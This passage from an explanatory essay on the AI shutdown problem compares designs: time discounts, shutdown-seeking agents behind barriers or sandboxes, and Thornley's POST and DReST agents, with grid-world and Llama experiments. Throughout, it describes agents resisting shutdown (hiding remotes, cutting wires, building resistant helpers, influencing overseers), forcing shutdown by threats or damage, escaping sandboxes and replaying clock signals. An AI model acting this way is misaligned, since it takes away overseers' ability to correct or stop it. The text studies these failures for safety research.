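Even a stable discount doesn't prevent a series of short plans from adding up to a long one. Suppose the agent can either make paperclips or build equipment that doubles its output rate every d minutes. Building for t minutes first multiplies its later output by 2^(t/d), but a discount with a half-life of h minutes divides the value of each paperclip by 2^(t/h). If the half-life is 10 minutes and the doubling time is 20, building for 20 minutes doubles the output but divides the value of each paperclip by four, so the agent makes paperclips immediately. If the doubling time is 5 minutes, building for 10 minutes quadruples the output and only halves the value of each paperclip, so the agent keeps building as long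 as growth continues at that rate.

The commenter who raised this objection thought a discount would be safer if power grew more slowly than the discount reduced value, and if gaining power meant giving up paperclips. When the same action produces both power and paperclips, the agent doesn't have to choose between them. Suppose that in every five-minute period, the quickest way to make paperclips also doubles the agent's equipment. After an hour, the agent has 4,096 times the equipment it started with, though it never planned more than five minutes ahead.

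## The case for making shutdown the goal

Designs with a timer or a time penalty give the agent a job and add a reason to stop. A designer can instead make stopping the agent's only goal and put an obstacle in front of the off-switch. Suppose the laundry agent's switch is in a box that its owner will unlock once 40 shirts are folded. The agent doesn't value folded shirts, but it folds them if that is the easiest way to reach the switch. This reverses Russell's coffee argument, because the agent has no reason to resist anyone who might switch it off.

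### Why the sign of the reward matters

The formal basis for this idea is a result about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It predicts percepts using semimeasures, which resemble probability distributions but can add up to less than 1. If the only possible percepts have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, for example, 0.1 is missing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing part as the chance that the agent dies:

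chance of death at step t = 1 − the sum of the probabilities of all percepts at step t.

Each percept's probability depends on the agent's history and latest action. The interpretation makes sense because the agent is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no new percept arrives, the rule has no input and the agent can't act again.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent maximizing its expected reward treats death exactly like a state it can never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. Whether it seeks death therefore depends on how its other rewards compare with 0. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and it has some action with a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can.

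Suppose an agent's reward is 0.6 per step for folding and 0.2 for standing idle. Over 600 steps, folding totals 360 and dying at once totals 0, so the agent folds. If the designer subtracts 1 from both rewards, folding is still better than standing idle, but 600 steps of it total −240, and the agent prefers to die at once. In the standard theory, subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change an agent's choices, but it does here because the value of death stays at 0. If the designer represented death as an explicit state and lowered its reward too, the agent would go back to folding.

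AIXI can't run on any real computer, but a similar effect occurs in practice. A commenter in a later discussion noted that reinforcement learning systems often receive negative rewards until an episode ends, which gives them an incentive to end it quickly, sometimes by destroying themselves.

AIXI never observes its own death, so each time it survives a risk it becomes more confident that its environment is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the chance of dying from the actions it takes falls towards 0, whatever the true chance. They don't apply this result to faulty switches, but it suggests that an agent whose off switch failed a few times by chance would underestimate the chance of it working and might look for a more drastic way to shut itself down.

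One proposal is to use negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so instead of improving itself further, so nobody would have to specify the dangerous level of capability in advance. Its proponents also warned that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design.

### A harmless goal behind a barrier

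The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson developed the idea into a design in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*. They call the barrier an unfriendly environment. People remove it after the agent completes its tasks, but the agent can also get past it by developing a dangerous ability. If its designers worry about hacking, for instance, they can keep the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The agent then works for access to the safe unless it can break the lock, in which case it does so and shuts itself down.

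Goldstein and Robinson claim that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. A designer could define it as computing use below some threshold, and train the agent by rewarding it for pressing a shutdown button. They also claim that the same goal would work for any task. They admit that training could still go wrong. The agent might come to value pressing the button and disconnect it so that it could keep pressing, or it might try to shut down as many times as possible.

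The design should also reduce entrenchment, because an agent that has shut down can't go on making sure that it succeeded. Goldstein and Robinson add, drawing on Descartes, that a thinking agent can be certain that it exists, so it can't falsely believe that it has already shut down. But before it tries, the agent can still doubt that the attempt will work. If it expects only one try, it might disempower people first so that they can't stop it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that trying to disempower people might itself provoke them into blocking the shutdown, so simply trying the switch is more reliable.

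That reply is convincing if the agent has a good switch and cares only about reaching the off state. It is weaker if the agent wants to stay off forever. A commenter on an earlier draft objected that such an agent has a reason to permanently disempower humanity before it shuts down, because otherwise people might revive it. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge a different problem if the agent wants only a temporary shutdown: it might have other plans for later and set up defences to protect itself while it is off.

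They regard the tripwire as perhaps the biggest advantage. If a robot escapes from a locked room, finds a shutdown button in the next room and presses it, people learn of the escape without having to watch for it. The obvious worry is that the agent has a reason to develop dangerous abilities. They answer that such abilities help with most goals, and that this agent would use them only to shut down. In an earlier draft, they suggested giving the agent the goal of either not developing the dangerous ability or shutting down. A harmless agent has already met this goal, so it has no reason to become dangerous. But the goal also gives it no reason to do useful work, such as folding laundry, so the designer would have to supply one.

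They also expect a shutdown-seeking agent that builds another AI to give it a shutdown goal, because the agent faces the same dangers as its own designers. A commenter replied that the agent needs to control the new AI only until the agent itself shuts down. It could keep the new AI under control while people inspect the work, then switch itself off, leaving the new AI free to pursue another goal. The commenter is right that a goal about the agent's own shutdown gives it no reason to care what the new AI does afterwards.

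### Threats as a way to the switch

Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents because such agents would manipulate people into switching them off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise requires that an agent not force its own shutdown. In their draft, Goldstein and Robinson replied that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, because the agent would simply shut itself down and people could start again with another.

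Several readers objected that people switch off an AI most readily when it does something terrible. One wrote that killing thousands of people would certainly work. Suppose the laundry agent loses 1 unit for every step it is on. Folding all 40 shirts takes 600 steps, so the agent loses 600 units. Smashing plates for 30 steps has a 90 per cent chance of making the owner open the box, and if that fails, the agent can still fold the shirts. The agent therefore smashes plates, because it loses only 30 + 0.1 × 600 = 90 units on average.

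The published version has a better answer, which is to let the owner respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown. This cuts the agent's computing power until it is almost off and too weak to cause trouble. If she leaves it like this for 1,000 steps before switching it off, and it loses 1 unit per step, its loss from smashing plates is 30 + 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 600 = 990 units, so it prefers to fold. The draft also proposed two buttons, one for a "happy" shutdown that the agent wants and one for a "sad" shutdown that it wants to avoid, so that people have something to threaten it with.

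These answers require the owner to be able to weaken the agent before it does serious damage, and to stick to her policy under pressure. One reader explained that this is harder when an AI wants to be off, because shutting it down gives it what it demanded. If an AI instead threatens to blow up a building unless it gets money for a staples factory, shutting it down stops the threat and denies the AI what it wanted. Another reader thought people should commit to shutting down an AI that wants to be off as soon as it makes a plausible threat. They would lose its work but learn that its environment needed improvement.

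That policy may be sensible for an agent that can only threaten, but it doesn't protect people from one that does harm first. The barrier has to make honest work the easiest way to shutdown, and any harmless way around the barrier easier than a harmful one. This seems possible for laundry, but it is much harder for a task such as automating AI safety research, because causing a disaster may well be easier than doing the work. Goldstein and Robinson correctly point out that nobody has shown such barriers are impossible, but designers need a positive reason to trust a particular barrier before they run a powerful agent behind it.

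Even harmless manipulation makes the agent less useful, which Goldstein and Robinson call a safety tax. They suggest avoiding it by using shutdown-seeking agents only while testing a development process, then giving later agents ordinary goals, but those later agents would lack the tripwire. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that understanding better where resistance to shutdown comes from, and how far it extends, would help determine whether a safety tax is worth accepting.

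### A valve that opens with capability

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes giving an agent the primary goal of being shut down. If it fails at that, it pursues a secondary goal of being helpful to people. He compares this design to a safety valve on a boiler, except that capability, rather than pressure, opens the valve.

The agent starts inside two sandboxes, one within the other. A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Conitzer makes the outer one as strong as possible and the inner one deliberately weak, and puts a simple, fast shutdown button between them. Any ability that would worry the designers should provide a quick way out of the inner sandbox. If they worry about unrestricted web access, they can set up a public website that releases the agent when anyone visits it. An agent that can browse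 freely can visit the site itself, and one that can manipulate people can get them to visit it. If they worry about manipulation in particular, they can set puzzles about what people think and want. Solving these should be easier than manipulating a real person.

The goal needs careful wording. If the agent's only goal is to press the button, it may find a way to press it without shutting down. If its only goal is to be shut down, it may choose a destructive method. Conitzer suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down. He also describes a failure in which the agent first helps similar AIs shut down, because under some theories of rational choice, helping them is evidence that they will help it in return. Adding "without outside help from other AIs" to the goal might prevent this.

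He sketches a proof that developers who use the valve will never create a dangerous AI. It requires four assumptions:

- Below every dangerous set of capabilities there is a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers finish testing an AI between these two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That AI escapes immediately and presses the button.
- Developers then stop creating stronger AIs.

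The conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, but Conitzer says plainly that they are strong. Developers would have to anticipate every dangerous ability and avoid large jumps between one AI and the next. The last assumption is that people won't keep strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again after each unwanted shutdown, but they may. If they do, they eventually build the barrier that the design was meant to avoid, one that holds until the agent is already dangerous.

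### Late shutdowns and wasted effort

An agent might also be able to reach the button but delay pressing it. Conitzer gives the example of a language model that learned in earlier training to complete every objective. If it is told to shut down quickly, and to do some other job only if it can't, it might put off shutting down until it has done the job as well as possible, perhaps by making major changes in the world. An agent that does pursue shutdown above all might also delay, to improve its chances of success or to prepare a backup plan.

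*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way for the delay to arise. Steps towards shutdown are useful to an agent that is supposed to shut down, so a flawed reward function may reward the steps themselves. Suppose the laundry agent gets 1 unit for being off and 0.1 for each approach to the switch. It can walk away and come back for another 0.1 any number of times, but pressing the switch would end these rewards, so an agent with the goal of shutdown would have a reason to stay on.

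Lost productivity is a milder worry. The agent may look for a way out instead of working, and companies may reject the design for that reason. Conitzer expects that designers can make giving up the search the better choice for the agent before long. The locked box shows what this would require. Suppose again that the agent loses 1 unit per step, and that an attempt to pick the lock takes 60 steps. If the first attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, an agent that tries it and folds if it fails loses 60 + 0.8 × 600 = 540 units on average, which is better than the 600 it loses by folding straight away. If a second attempt has only a 5 per cent chance, it would raise the expected remaining loss from 600 to 630, so the agent starts folding. The owner loses one minute in most runs, but in one run out of five the agent picks the lock and she gets no laundry.

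A powerful AI could do more harm by shutting itself down late than early, because people might have come to depend on it completely by then. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an agent either solves right away or never solves.

### Money for a day, then off

In an online forum, Yonadav Shavit proposed a version with a real deadline. The agent would maximize the expected amount of money in a bank account for one day, and then maximize the probability of shutting itself off. Shavit thought the agent could still do a lot of damage in that day, but probably wouldn't end the world.

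Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that this agent's objective changes at a set time, but its horizon isn't limited. He also asked whether ending the world would be the agent's most reliable way to make sure people never turned it on again.

Shavit replied that the objective doesn't change. The agent maximizes one total from the start, and money that arrives after the first day adds nothing to it. The reward for shutting off also doesn't depend on staying off, so the agent gains nothing by preventing people from restarting it. This answers Hatfield-Dodds's question as he put it, but people could still be a threat if they might prevent the first shutdown, so Shavit would give the agent its own switch and make it very hard for anyone to interfere.

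He added that a designer could make money more attractive than a tiny increase in the probability of shutdown, say from 0.9999 to 0.99999. If shutdown is worth as much to the agent as $1 million, the increase is worth $90, and during the day the agent can probably earn more by trading. When the day ends, it can't earn any more, so the $90 is the only gain left. It helps to let the shutdown reward fall over time, slowly at first and then much faster, as Shavit later suggested. If the reward falls by 0.01 per cent an hour, each hour of delay costs $100, so the agent won't spend more than 54 minutes on extra precautions.

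The agent might also try to extend the day. Shavit imagined a space probe, launched ten years earlier, that broadcasts the time with a cryptographic signature, and an agent built to accept no other clock. The signature would stop anyone from forging a time the probe hasn't yet sent, but it alone wouldn't keep the agent from blocking new signals and replaying an old one to make the day last longer.

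### Compared with a penalty at the deadline

A shutdown-seeking agent works only as long as a barrier keeps it from the switch, so its designer has to judge how hard the barrier is to get past for an agent whose abilities may be unknown. Dalrymple's timer needs no barrier, because the agent has reason to leave the switch alone until near the deadline. The timer's designer instead has to choose a large enough penalty and a good test of whether the agent is off.

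| Event | Agent that seeks shutdown | Agent with a penalty at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A way to switch off opens early | Switches off and leaves the job unfinished | Keeps working until close to the deadline |
| The owner tries to switch it off early | Lets her, and may have provoked her to do it | Has a reason to resist, because it loses reward |
| The switch jams at the deadline | Keeps looking for another way to be off | Looks for another way until the check has passed |

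If the barrier fails early, the agent shuts down before it finishes folding the owner's laundry, which is much safer than having it keep working against her wishes. The shutdown-seeking agent is more dangerous if the barrier holds and nobody opens the box after the shirts are folded. It then has no reason to give up, and threats or sabotage may be its only remaining options.

An owner who wants a deadline could fit the box with a lock that opens at step 600. The lock alone wouldn't get the laundry folded, because an agent that wants only to be off could simply wait. Conitzer's secondary objective gives the agent something to do while it waits, but if shutdown takes strict priority, the agent will fold only when folding doesn't lower its chance of shutting down even slightly. The lock also gives the agent a motive to move the clock forward, which the timer agent doesn't have. Shavit's signed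 time signals would help with this, because the agent would have to forge a later time and couldn't get one by replaying an old signal.

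## The case for an agent with no preference about when it stops

A shutdown-seeking agent behind a time lock has a motive to move the clock forward, and an agent with a shutdown timer has a motive to resist anyone who tries to stop it early. Both motives come from caring when the run ends. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes an agent that has no preference about when it stops. Its goal contains no deadline, and its owner either stops it herself or sets a clock to do so.

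### Ranking runs only against runs of the same length

A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, which has two parts:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

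"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when offered both, and has no preference if it picks between them at random.

A laundry agent with POST always picks a 600-step run with 40 shirts over a 600-step run with 39. It picks at random between a 300-step run with 20 shirts and a 600-step run with 40, and still does so if the longer run yields 39 shirts, or only one.

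Preferences with gaps like this are called incomplete. No ordinary utility function can represent them, because the short run would need the same utility as both a long run with 40 shirts and a long run with 39, but the agent prefers 40 to 39. People seem to have similar gaps. Thornley describes choosing at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, even when the mint has chocolate chips, but always choosing mint with chips over plain mint. If one option becomes bad enough, a person starts to prefer the other, but an agent that satisfies POST never prefers one run to another of a different length, however bad either is.

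### What the theorems rule out

Three theorems in *The shutdown problem*, an earlier paper by the same philosopher, provide the reason for giving up complete preferences. They concern an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed.

According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button will try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent thinks one step ahead, has consistent preferences, favors a higher chance of the outcome it prefers, and doesn't mind tampering in itself.

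The second theorem shows how hard it is for a useful agent to avoid such preferences. It assumes completeness, meaning the agent can always rank two options or count them as equal. If two options are equal, any improvement to one of them breaks the tie. Suppose an agent can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in each. Of the 36 pairs of a short run with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6, so it has a reason to influence the button in at least 30.

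The third theorem shows that an agent that will ever accept less now for more later will, in some cases, also accept less now to influence the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Since most useful work requires patience, there is less reason to expect that the sacrifice involved in tampering will be enough to prevent it.

An agent with POST has incomplete preferences, so the second and third theorems, which assume completeness, don't apply to it. The first theorem doesn't assume completeness, but it applies only to an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed. An agent with POST has no such preference if pressing the button changes only how long it runs.

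### Why the agent won't pay to change the odds

Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random between short and long runs need not also pick at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because real choices are never between one definite length and another. A competent agent always gives some probability to being stopped early and some to being stopped late, and resisting only changes these probabilities.

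He then adds the condition that an agent won't spend resources to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. For example, if an ice cream shop chose your flavour by spinning a wheel and you had no preference between the flavours, you wouldn't pay the assistant a dollar to bias the wheel. He expects competent agents to meet this condition anyway, and training should encourage it because it avoids waste.

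This condition, together with POST extended from definite runs to gambles, implies what Thornley calls Neutrality. If one plan is at least as good as another for every possible run length and better for at least one, a neutral agent always chooses it over the other, however the two plans affect the probabilities of the lengths. Thornley earlier called a similar condition Timestep Dominance. One plan timestep-dominates another if its expected utility given shutdown at a particular step is at least as high for every possible step and higher for at least one.

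Suppose the laundry agent's owner can stop it with a remote control and will probably do so at step 300. The agent can hide the remote in 15 steps, the time it takes to fold one shirt.

| Plan | Shirts if stopped at step 300 | Shirts if stopped at step 600 | Chance of running to step 600 | Expected shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the remote alone | 20 | 40 | 10% | 22 |
| Hide the remote | 19 | 39 | 90% | 37 |

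An agent that maximizes expected shirts hides the remote, because it expects to make 37 shirts if it does and 22 if it doesn't. A neutral agent only compares runs of the same length. Hiding the remote reduces its output from 20 shirts to 19 in a short run, and from 40 to 39 in a long one. It places no value on the extra chance of a long run, so it leaves the remote alone.

The argument works only if resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because the agent can't also spend that time and energy on its work. This is less obvious when the agent has no work left. If the basket holds only 20 shirts and the agent has folded them by step 300, it can hide the remote at step 301 without losing a shirt. Hiding the remote and leaving it alone then tie, and the agent would pick between them at random. A small penalty for using energy would break the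 tie in the owner's favour. Thornley also suggests other ways to discourage resistance, such as training the agent to dislike it.

### Planning ahead without counting the odds

Neutrality doesn't settle a choice between a plan that is better for short runs and one that is better for long runs. With some further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule called Neutrality+. For each possible run length, the agent works out a plan's expected utility given that length. It then adds up these figures and chooses the plan with the largest total:

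- An expected utility maximizer compares plans by Σ p(length given the plan) × u(plan given the length).
- An agent with Neutrality+ compares them by Σ u(plan given the length).

Suppose the laundry agent could spend 300 steps building a machine that then folds a shirt every 10 steps. It would have no folded shirts at step 300 and 50 at step 600, 30 from the machine and 20 folded by hand. These two counts add up to 50. Folding by hand throughout would give 20 shirts at step 300 and 40 at step 600, which add up to 60, so the agent folds by hand.

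The designer can change this by giving more weight to utility in long runs. If a shirt counts nine times as much in a 600-step run, building the machine is worth 9 × 50 = 450 and folding by hand is worth 20 + 9 × 40 = 380. The agent then builds the machine, as a maximizer would if it believed it had a 90 per cent chance of running to step 600 whatever it did. The agent still leaves the remote alone, because that is worth 380 and hiding it is worth 370.

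Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that she can't affect her chance of dying at any moment. She would still save for the future and take care to avoid serious injury, but she wouldn't try to postpone her death, because that would seem pointless. The agent needn't have any false beliefs about shutdown, and it can know that hiding the remote would prevent it.

The agent is also reckless, because the threat of shutdown doesn't deter it. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that makes money for its user can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. The chance that it will still be running is 99 per cent if it works honestly and 1 per cent if it steals. On average, the user would get about $100 from honest work and $3 from theft. The agent steals anyway, because stealing brings in more whether it stops early ($2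 rather than $1) or keeps running ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is a fair reply for theft, but it assumes that people can recover from the agent's first mistake.

### Rewarding variety in run length

An ordinary reward function would teach the laundry agent to prefer long runs, since it can fold more shirts in them. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a different one, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent does the same task many times in a series, and its reward falls when it repeats a run length. Applied to laundry, the reward for folding c shirts would be

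λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run in the series, a is the number of earlier runs with the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. The designer picks λ between 0 and 1, and m is the most shirts the agent could fold in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run and a perfect long run start out equal.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has done ten runs, seven short and three long. Another short run would earn it 0.9² = 0.81 times the basic reward, while a long run would earn it 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 times the basic reward.

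The agent can't see or remember the lengths of its earlier runs, so its best policy is to choose a length at random. If it had that information, it would alternate between lengths, and each choice would be deterministic. Over 32 perfect runs, always choosing the same length earns a total reward of about 15.9, while tossing a fair coin each time earns about 32.7 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that in any series of more than one run, a policy that maximizes expected reward randomizes as evenly as possible and does the task as well as possible at each length.

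However, the reward doesn't determine when the agent randomly chooses how long to run. A capable agent might choose at the start, plan its work around that length, and then learn to keep people from interfering with the plan. An experiment in which nobody else can stop the agent wouldn't reveal this behavior.

### Coins in a small grid

Thornley and colleagues first tried DReST on agents that collect coins in small grids. In the main example, a run ends after 4 steps unless the agent enters a square with a button that adds 4 more. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and a coin worth 3 in a long one. The agents learned with a simple method that uses no neural network and stores separate action probabilities for each situation.

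The experiment measured usefulness as the share of coin value the agent collected out of the total available for the run length it chose. It measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, the entropy is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one.

After 131,072 runs, ten agents with the DReST reward averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, while ten agents with an ordinary reward averaged 0.20 and 0.94. The DReST agents were therefore only slightly less useful, although this measure of usefulness doesn't penalize an agent for choosing a short run with a less valuable coin.

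A real designer may not know m, the best possible result for each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore also tested agents without dividing by m, varying the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. At a score of 0.5, an agent picks one length about 89 per cent of the time, so its choice is uneven but still random. They argue that this is enough, because an agent that chooses its run length at random, even with unequal odds, would still have no reason to spend resources making the odds more unequal.

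### Held-out grids and language models

These agents were trained and tested in the same grid, so the results didn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to a new one. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 others. None of the test grids appeared in training, even in rotated or reflected form. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written descriptions of a similar choice, and tested it on 1,000 new ones with higher coin values. Each figure in the table is an average over five training runs.

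| System | Reward | Usefulness on the test set | Neutrality on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST networks were more useful. With PPO, the ordinary agent's usefulness fell from 0.947 on its training grids to 0.667 on new ones, while the DReST agent's fell from 0.886 to 0.742. The researchers suggest that random choices kept the networks from memorizing their training grids. The two groups also chose different mixes of short and long runs, so part of the gap may come from how hard those runs were.

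In a shorter experiment with PPO and DReST, more varied training raised test neutrality from 0.524 with just 34 designs to 0.805 with all 976 variants of them. This makes the result encouraging for new grids of the same kind, but it provides little evidence about much larger changes of setting.

In another test, closer to shutdown itself, Cullen and colleagues gave the language models 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer's decision about when to shut them down. In the published example, leaving the overseer alone gives a 90 per cent chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10 per cent chance of a late one with 46. Influencing the overseer gives a 25 per cent chance of an early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75 per cent chance of a late one with 30. Influence has the higher expected value, 24.5 coins against 23.5, but yields fewer coins whether shutdown comes early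 or late. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent.

That is a large drop, but a neutral agent would never have chosen influence. A score of 47 per cent is about what a model would get if it had only learned to pick between the two options at random. The test therefore doesn't show that choosing randomly between run lengths leads a model to refuse to give anything up for a longer run, and the whole proposal depends on that step. Cullen and colleagues leave a fuller test of it to future work.

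### Helpers that aren't neutral

An agent that is neutral about its own shutdown may still build a successor that isn't. Thornley accepts this concern but replies that the easiest successor to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral. To make an equally capable successor that wasn't neutral, the agent would probably have to retrain the copy, and would then face its own problem of getting the retrained copy to do what the agent wanted. People could also watch for such training more easily than for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

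This reply works for copies, but a folding machine without a stop routine isn't a copy. Whether the agent wants to leave one running depends on its preferences between runs of the same length. If it counts only shirts folded before its own shutdown, a machine that outlasts it adds no extra value. If it counts shirts however late they are folded, as under formula C, the machine adds value whether the agent stops at step 300 or step 600. Neutrality then gives the agent no reason not to leave the machine running, and hiding it from the owner also increases the agent's utility at both lengths.

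A neutral agent may even build a helper to resist shutdown on its behalf, if it does so before it learns some news. Thornley gives an example in which an agent has earned $2 and may or may not be able to earn $3 more:

- Half the time the news is bad. The agent then runs for the longer time and earns nothing more.
- Half the time the news is good. The agent then has a four-in-five chance of an early stop, and earns the extra $3 if it avoids one.

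The agent's long runs average $2.50 in total. A robot that resisted shutdown only after good news could turn three in four of those early stops into long runs. This would raise the average for long runs to $3.33 and leave the average for short runs at $2, so the agent would build the robot if it were free. Soares and colleagues had found the same fault in their own design for a shutdown button.

Thornley doesn't expect this to cause much trouble, because building the robot would cost money. If it costs $1, the averages become $2.33 and $1, and the agent does better without it. But by the same arithmetic, a price below about 42 cents wouldn't deter the agent if both lengths are weighted equally. He adds that the agent would choose the cheapest way to build the robot, which would probably be easy to notice, so people could shut the agent down.

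### When surviving is a good sign

An agent can also favour resistance because success would be evidence of its own abilities. Suppose the laundry agent thinks that if it hides the remote and is still running after step 300, it must be good at getting its way, and could probably borrow the neighbour's machine and finish 60 shirts. Under Neutrality+, hiding the remote is worth 19 + 60 = 79 and leaving it alone is worth 60, so the agent hides it.

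Thornley has two main answers. First, if the agent left the remote alone and was still on, that would also be good news, because it would suggest that the owner is happy to let it work. Second, if surviving is evidence of power, surviving after hardly trying is stronger evidence, so the agent should put very little effort into resisting. In his example, that effort raises its chance of staying on from 0.1 to 0.1001. The second answer is ingenious, but it relies on the agent reasoning carefully about very unlikely events, and nobody has shown that trained systems do this.

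### Obstacles that don't count as shutdown

A neutral robot that counted being run over as being shut down would cross the road without looking. Thornley suggests that "shutdown" can mean receiving a specific signal, which avoids this problem. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot is certain that the signal will come at step 5. If it crosses now, it has an even chance of earning 4 or being hit and earning nothing, for an expected value of 2. If it waits one step for the cars to pass, it earns 3. The signal comes at the same time either way, so the two runs have the same length, and the robot prefers to wait because it expects to earn more.

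The same reasoning applies to people who get in an agent's way. If the laundry agent's owner pulls the plug instead of using the remote, the agent loses shirts without receiving the signal. So it has as much reason to guard the plug as the robot has to avoid cars.

The definition also leaves a gap between receiving the shutdown signal and shutting down. If the signal arrives at step 300, the run's length is 300 even if the machine keeps working. The agent would therefore fold more shirts if it cut the wire between the receiver and the power switch beforehand. The designer has to put that wire out of the agent's reach or separately train the agent to obey. Measuring length by when the machine shuts down would remove this motive but bring back the carelessness about traffic.

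### Whether the gaps fill in

An agent with incomplete preferences can end up with less of what it wants. Suppose the laundry agent expects a long run with 40 shirts, and someone offers it a short run with 20 instead. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It may then trade the short run for a long run with 39 shirts, which leaves it one shirt worse off than when it started. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to prevent it.

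Thornley replies that the agent could make a plan and stick to it. After giving up 40 shirts, it would refuse 39. Some philosophers consider this irrational because the agent's choice then depends on the past. Thornley answers that the designer only needs to know whether an agent can behave this way, and it plainly can.

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about AI alignment, argued in 2023 that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. They assume that an agent keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. An agent with a long run of 39 shirts would then refuse to swap it for a short run of 20, and so could never swap the short run for a long run of 40. By committing to both swaps, it would gain a shirt. Thornley's reply works here too, because a plan to make these two swaps needn't become a lasting preference for long runs. The reply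 is less convincing if swaps come up often and unpredictably, because the best standing plan might then look much like a complete set of preferences.

He also points out that a neutral agent's preferences will already be complete in practice. The gaps are in its preferences between definite run lengths, and a deployed agent faces only choices that leave every length possible. But the agent then violates a different principle, independence. If you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. The agent with the robot breaks this rule because, before the news, it arranges for resistance that it would reject afterwards.

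Violating independence can also lead an agent to make losing trades, and Thornley acknowledges that the agent might edit its preferences to avoid them. He expects such editing to be difficult, to have drawbacks for the agent, and usually to be visible. These are reasonable guesses about future systems, but he can't prove them the way he can prove the step from POST to Neutrality.

### A clock outside the goal

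An owner who wants a neutral laundry agent off after ten minutes can set a clock to send the shutdown signal at step 600. She can also weight its utility so that it plans its work for a run of that length. The agent won't give up even one shirt to delay the signal or bring it forward. If she changes her mind at step 200, she can send the signal then, whereas an agent with a shutdown timer has a reason to prevent her from doing so. Being able to change the stopping time matters if the right time limit is hard to choose. Thornley and colleagues think a shutdown timer would be helpful, but they also think there may be no duration both long enough to preserve an agent's capabilities and short enough to be safe.

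A neutral agent has no incentive to stop, so if the clock jams, it carries on folding. It wouldn't repair the clock, because the repair would take time and affect nothing except the length of the run. Thornley criticizes Armstrong's and Holtman's indifference designs because their agents have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands, but his own agent seems to share this weakness. An agent facing a penalty of 60,000 for running past step 600 would look for another way to switch itself off. The owner can't add that penalty and keep the agent neutral, because the penalty creates a preference between run lengths.

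She can add a preference about helpers, since POST allows almost any preference between runs of the same length. For example, the agent could prefer runs in which every helper shuts down when the agent does. It would then have a reason to connect the folding machine and the basket script to the same shutdown signal, if its goal correctly identified them as helpers.

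## Can "off" be defined to include the helpers?

A neutral agent can prefer its helpers to stop when it does only if its goal includes a way to identify them and check that they have stopped. Most of the other designs need the same thing. Dalrymple's timer subtracts its penalty if the agent isn't off, Linsefors's time charge includes a term for the probability that the agent is off, and a shutdown-seeking agent's only goal is to be off. Soares and colleagues noticed that once an agent can build subagents, its score for shutting down must depend on its earlier actions, including whether it built a successor that nobody can shut down, as well as on its last action, such as cutting the power to its original hardware.

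Mathematical models usually settle what counts as "off" by definition. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) defines it as a state that the agent can never leave. The paper acknowledges that this definition lets an agent resist shutdown for a while, even by inappropriately influencing the decision, as long as it shuts down later. An agent with a deadline could therefore satisfy the definition and still shut down hours late. A real computer with a working power button can also be turned back on, and turning it off doesn't stop a copy of the agent on another computer.

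### What a goal of shutting down has to achieve

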